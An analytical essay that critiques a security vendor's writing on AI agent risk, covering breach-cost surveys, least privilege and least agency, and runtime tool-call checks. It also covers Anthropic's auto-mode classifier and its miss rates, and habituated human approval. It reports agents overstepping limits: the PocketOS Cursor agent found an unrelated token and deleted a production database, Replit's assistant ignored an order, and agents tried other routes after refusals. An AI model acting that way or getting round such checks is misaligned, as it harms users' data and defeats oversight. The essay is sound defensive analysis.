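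The post's worst error is Underkoffler's claim that, according to IBM's 2025 report, organisations using AI extensively in security operations faced average breach costs of $4.88 million. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a study of 600 organisations that had suffered breaches, that figure is the previous year's average for all organisations. The 2025 average was $4.44 million. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security averaged $3.62 million, and those that used none averaged $5.52 million. IBM therefore associated this use of AI with lower costs, while the post leaves the opposite impression. The mistake may be innocent, because one chart in the 2025 report still uses $4.88 million as its baseline.

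Underkoffler expected the figure to rise as agents gained access to more sensitive systems. The overall average rose to a record $4.99 million in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), but IBM attributes the increase to detection, escalation and lost business, which doesn't show whether agents contributed.

A different figure in the 2025 report would have supported the post better. Thirteen per cent of the organisations, only about 78, reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM's headline finding doesn't show how many of the other organisations also lacked them. If nearly all did, the 97% would be weak evidence of what caused the breaches. But it at least concerns access to AI systems, unlike the $4.88 million.

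### A survey of agents exceeding their scope

The survey closest to Underkoffler's argument is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). In it, 53% of organisations said their agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% said this never happens. Forty-seven percent reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

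According to the Alliance's announcement, Zenity commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance ran it online in September and November 2025, received 445 responses from IT and security professionals, and analyzed them. Because the Alliance did the analysis, there is some protection against a slanted reading of the answers, but the questions could still be slanted. In the announcement, Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, called scope violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't answer "never". That includes respondents who answered "occasionally", which is hardly routine, and the 39% who gave an answer other than "never" or "occasionally".

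It is also unclear what the respondents were reporting. An agent whose account lets it delete files has not bypassed any control when it deletes one, even if nobody meant it to. "Exceeding intended permissions" could describe that case, a stolen credential or a badly written policy, and each calls for a different fix. In the same survey, 44% had little or no confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents, so many were estimating something they couldn't see well. The true rate could just as easily be higher than 53% as lower.

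The survey in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* asked how organisations grant access. Only 32.7% limited each agent to what its task required, although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. The question about granting access gives a better idea of the problem because people can answer it from their own practice, without having to detect anything. The answers support Underkoffler's view that surplus access is common, without relying on the 97% figure.

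### Are agents really like service accounts?

The main objection is the title of a piece by the identity company Okta (2026), *AI agents are not service accounts*. A service account follows its program's code, but persuasive text can change what an agent does next. An agent also usually acts for a particular person, whose name won't appear in a service account's log. Valenzuela argues that unusual activity stands out in a service account because it normally has one function, a regular schedule and a small set of requests. An agent's requests vary with its task, and a compromised agent can still present a valid identity from a familiar address.

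This is a serious problem for the advice to monitor agents for unusual behaviour. If a company defines an agent's usual pattern narrowly, the alarm will go off whenever somebody gives the agent a new job, and if the pattern is wide enough to avoid that, the alarm may well miss an attack. Valenzuela still recommends learning each agent's normal behaviour and watching for changes, such as a sudden request for an entire database. That should catch crude misuse, but it would be a mistake to expect it to work as reliably as it does with a backup program.

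Underkoffler doesn't claim that the two behave alike. The post on citizen development describes agents as a mixture of applications, machines and human users, and the insider comparison is largely about their independence. Okta wants to keep most of the controls that companies already use for privileged accounts. In *Why AI agents must be treated as privileged users*, an Okta product manager calls agents "privileged machine identities", which is very close to Underkoffler's phrase. Underkoffler and Okta disagree mainly about what an agent's identity should contain and how long its access should last.

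In Okta's demonstration, a security analyst asked an agent to investigate a server. The system issued a certificate for that session only and recorded both the analyst and the agent. The agent never held a credential it could read or keep. During testing, the model refused to open the server's password file but agreed, after a few attempts, to examine the memory of a running program. A rule on the server blocked it from doing so. Okta was showing its own product under conditions it chose, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the agent being predictable.

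Underkoffler's advice about the credential holds up well. A company can record who owns a token, reduce the access it gives and revoke it when the project ends, however erratically the agent behaves. The comparison misleads if a company uses it to justify giving an agent a long-lived credential, as many do with service accounts, or leaving out the person the agent is working for. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab project on this second problem aims to let people delegate limited authority to agents while keeping a clear chain of accountability. In the payroll example, an owner's name in the inventory would have shown the company whom to call after the salary leaked, but the personnel system could have prevented the leak only by identifying the colleague who was asking.

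## Least privilege, runtime checks and human approval

A company that knows which agents it has and who owns them still has to stop them from doing harm. Underkoffler recommends four main controls for this across the Zenity post on the agentic list and the opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. The table applies them to the invented invoice agent, which reads suppliers' invoices and answers their emails.

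| Control | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent opening payroll files, which its job doesn't involve | Misuse of the invoices and the mail account, which it needs |
| Identity boundaries | A second agent borrowing the invoice agent's token | Harm the invoice agent does under its own identity |
| Runtime enforcement on tool calls | An email to an outside address straight after the agent reads another supplier's prices | Harm that no rule describes, or that the check misjudges |
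| Response | Further leaks, once somebody stops the agent and revokes its token | The first leak |

In the opinion piece, Underkoffler argues that no single checkpoint is enough, because the risk builds up over an agent's life. The risk starts when a company decides what the agent is for and how much it may do on its own. Designers then turn that decision into identities, tool permissions, delegation paths and rules about memory. Once the agent is running, nobody can fully predict what it will encounter, so the company has to keep watching what it does.

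The later stages depend on the earlier ones. A runtime check has no basis for blocking a friendly email about someone else's prices unless people have already decided that the invoice agent should discuss only a supplier's own payments.

Underkoffler calls this defence in depth "the only strategy that reflects this reality", which is too strong for simple agents. A read-only login is enough to keep a mail summariser from sending anything through that account. Layers are worth adding when the agent needs dangerous access, and they help only if they fail for different reasons. Two checks that rely on a model reading the same malicious email may well fail together.

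### Least privilege and least agency

A permitted action may still fall outside the agent's task. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices the company's subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company may well allow payments of that size to that vendor, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

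Refusing a request doesn't necessarily keep an agent to its task either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several requests and then saw the agent continue another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the software trade group BSA told NIST, the US standards institute, that "static policy enforcement" is difficult because agents switch between tools.

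OWASP's answer is least agency, which restricts what an agent may decide alone, whereas least privilege restricts what it can reach. Under least privilege, a shop's refund agent would get the refund function and the orders it is working on, but not the staff records. With least agency, it could refund up to $50 by itself but would have to ask a manager about anything larger.

Chris Hughes, who summarized the OWASP list in his newsletter, is also Zenity's vice president of security strategy. Hughes's post on the company's blog is titled "Least Privilege Isn't Enough for AI Agents. You Need Least Agency", though it opens by calling least privilege foundational. Underkoffler doesn't use the phrase "least agency" in either piece on the OWASP list, but the opinion piece includes autonomy, along with scope and access, among the first things a company should decide.

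In practice, least privilege and least agency overlap a good deal. If the payment system refuses refunds above $50 without a manager's code, the limit on the agent's autonomy is also a limit on its permissions. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent can ignore it, as Replit's assistant ignored an order to change nothing. Least agency is therefore most useful for deciding how much autonomy a task needs, and the company still needs another mechanism to enforce that limit.

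### Checking each tool call

Underkoffler's remedy for tool misuse is "inline policy enforcement", which Zenity sells. This kind of software generally sits between the agent and its tools, checks each proposed call against a policy, and allows or blocks it. It can also take earlier calls into account, which ordinary access rules usually don't.

Some policies are fixed rules, such as a list of approved addresses, which give the same answer every time but only cover cases somebody thought of in advance. Other checks use a second model to judge whether an action fits what the user wanted. These can handle unforeseen cases, but they get some of them wrong. Simon Willison, whom Hughes quotes in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, remains unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is unpredictable. He prefers to have the operating system restrict the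 agent's access to files and the network, while Hughes wants to use both approaches.

Anthropic has published error rates for a model-based check, the "auto mode" of its coding agent Claude Code. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic explains that a classifier model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

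In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

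### What OWASP and Underkoffler ask of people

OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, and developers can build that step into the tool or into the system the tool calls. OWASP's example is an app that writes and publishes social media posts for its user, where the publishing function should require the user's approval before posting.

Underkoffler says much less. In the opinion piece, Underkoffler distinguishes problems that warrant investigation and human review from those that require immediate intervention, but doesn't explain how to tell them apart. The passage is about responding once something has started to go wrong, not about having people approve actions beforehand. In the Zenity post, Underkoffler adds that small errors can grow into large failures "before humans notice", and that companies must govern, verify and monitor the actions of agents that deal with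 users, especially when those actions involve payments, approvals or data exposure. Verification could include a person's approval, but Underkoffler doesn't say so.

### Approval by habit

The main objection to human approval is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's post on building auto mode reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These percentages don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they do push back when a request gives them something substantial to judge.

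Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a developer at work. Anthropic was also defending a feature it was about to switch on by default. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

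Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much better at reviewing agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among the rest, and this gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning people about agents is therefore unlikely to be enough.

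Weaker evidence suggests that reviewers become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. The study couldn't rule out that the agents had improved, and approving finished code is a different job from approving a command.

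Uninformative approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

Hughes takes a more charitable view of experienced users. According to Anthropic data that Hughes cites, they approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Hughes thinks they have deliberately moved from approving each action to supervising the whole job. That may be reasonable for work the user can undo, but an interruption comes too late if the damage takes only a few seconds.

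A person who reads every request can still be misled. OWASP covers this under exploitation of people's trust in agents (ASI09), and Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe "confident, polished explanations" that led operators to approve harmful actions. Commenting on the entry, Underkoffler warns that humans "over-trust agents". Sending fewer requests should help people who approve by habit, but it does little for those who read the agent's explanation and believe it.

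Resilient Cyber lists explicit confirmation among OWASP's remedies for ASI09. Confirmation alone doesn't help much, because someone who believes the agent's explanation will also confirm the action. OpenAI's more useful advice is to show the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Ideally, this description should come from outside the agent, for the same reason that Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier.

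### An invented example: 400 actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, 20 of them high-impact. A person who spends 15 seconds approving each action needs 100 minutes. Reviewing only the high-impact actions would allow five minutes for each in the same time.

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much attention would suffer. Assume that the day is one long session, and that the person stops 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. If dangerous requests are spread evenly over the day, the person who approves everything stops 6.5% of them:

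(50 × 17% + 350 × 5%) ÷ 400 = 6.5%

The person who sees only 20 requests never gets past the early part of the session and stops 17%, which is more than twice as good but still poor. Spending five minutes on each request ought to improve that, though Anthropic didn't test it.

The other 380 actions now go ahead without approval, so a lot depends on how the company picks the 20. If its rules miss two high-impact actions, no person sees them. Rules that sort actions one at a time would probably also miss the invoice agent's theft, because reading an invoice and sending an email each look routine.

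Asking for approval of the 20 is still the better policy, but the company also needs an automatic check on the rest. If that check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic's did, it would interrupt the agent by mistake once or twice a day, which seems tolerable.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database to a Cursor agent on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

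To do so, the agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a model's account of its own reasons is not reliable evidence.

Crane at first had to restore a three-month-old backup and rebuild bookings from payment records. Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account from Railway's side. The deletion had made the recent backups appear unavailable.

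Least privilege is the obvious control to try first. A token that could only edit domains would have prevented the deletion, but it isn't clear that PocketOS could have created one. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed and Crane's token had the broadest one, though he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane says Railway had no scoped tokens. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which workspace, project or environment the holder can reach, but they don't appear to separate editing a domain from deleting a volume. A token for the production project might therefore still have allowed the deletion.

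A firmer identity boundary would have worked better. Nobody gave the agent this token for its task. If PocketOS had kept the token out of every file the agent could read, this deletion would have failed regardless of the token's permissions.

A runtime rule against deleting volumes would also have prevented the deletion, if the command had passed through the check. The agent sent its request to an older Railway interface, bypassing the protections in the company's newer tools. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but they didn't stop this one.

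Human approval might have helped, depending on how the request was worded. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as having a person type the volume's name. If the request had named the production database, most people would probably have refused. But the command identified the volume only by a string of characters. If the agent had added that it was deleting a staging volume, a tired developer could easily have agreed.

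Response would have come too late, since the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's fix, announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), was to make deletions through its programming interface recoverable for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were. An agent can still request a deletion, but this fix would have saved PocketOS most of the trouble, regardless of what the token allowed or how carelessly somebody had approved the request. Underkoffler doesn't mention this kind of safeguard in either piece on the OWASP list. It wouldn't help with stolen data, which a company can't recall.

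### Zenity's interest in runtime enforcement

The Zenity post gives no test results for the runtime enforcement it promotes. A buyer can't tell how many harmful actions Zenity's "intent-based engine" catches, how many legitimate ones it blocks, or whether anyone outside the company has tested it. This is a serious gap because, in Anthropic's first published test of a similar check, the check missed about one harmful action in six.

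Even outside tests of auto mode need careful reading. The safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so that test is weak evidence of how much the check added.

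Runtime enforcement in general has better support than Zenity's version. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring companies about agents, but it doesn't need them to buy Zenity's product. OpenAI's guide says that no single layer of control can determine that an action is safe, and recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, payment systems should enforce payment limits, and code repositories should block unsafe changes.

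OpenAI also separates enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews an action and recommends asking a person. It warns that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Zenity's engine is meant to both judge actions and block them, so it shares features with both kinds of control. But if its decisions depend on a guess about intent, they can be wrong in the same way as an advisory check. OpenAI's guidance therefore supports Underkoffler's case for layers more clearly than it supports Zenity's engine.

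The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) asked for comments on agent security in January 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among the commenters that agents bring new threats, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. That is close to Underkoffler's position, though the summary doesn't test whether any control works.

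In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the more than 80 substantive comments for the Technology Policy Institute. Commenters most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation of the agent from other systems, and runtime governance. Several also wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes, and at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Many commenters sell such products, so their agreement is only partly independent of Zenity's commercial interest. Commenters also regarded continuous monitoring as essential but immature, which is a good reason to ask any vendor for its error rates before relying on its product.
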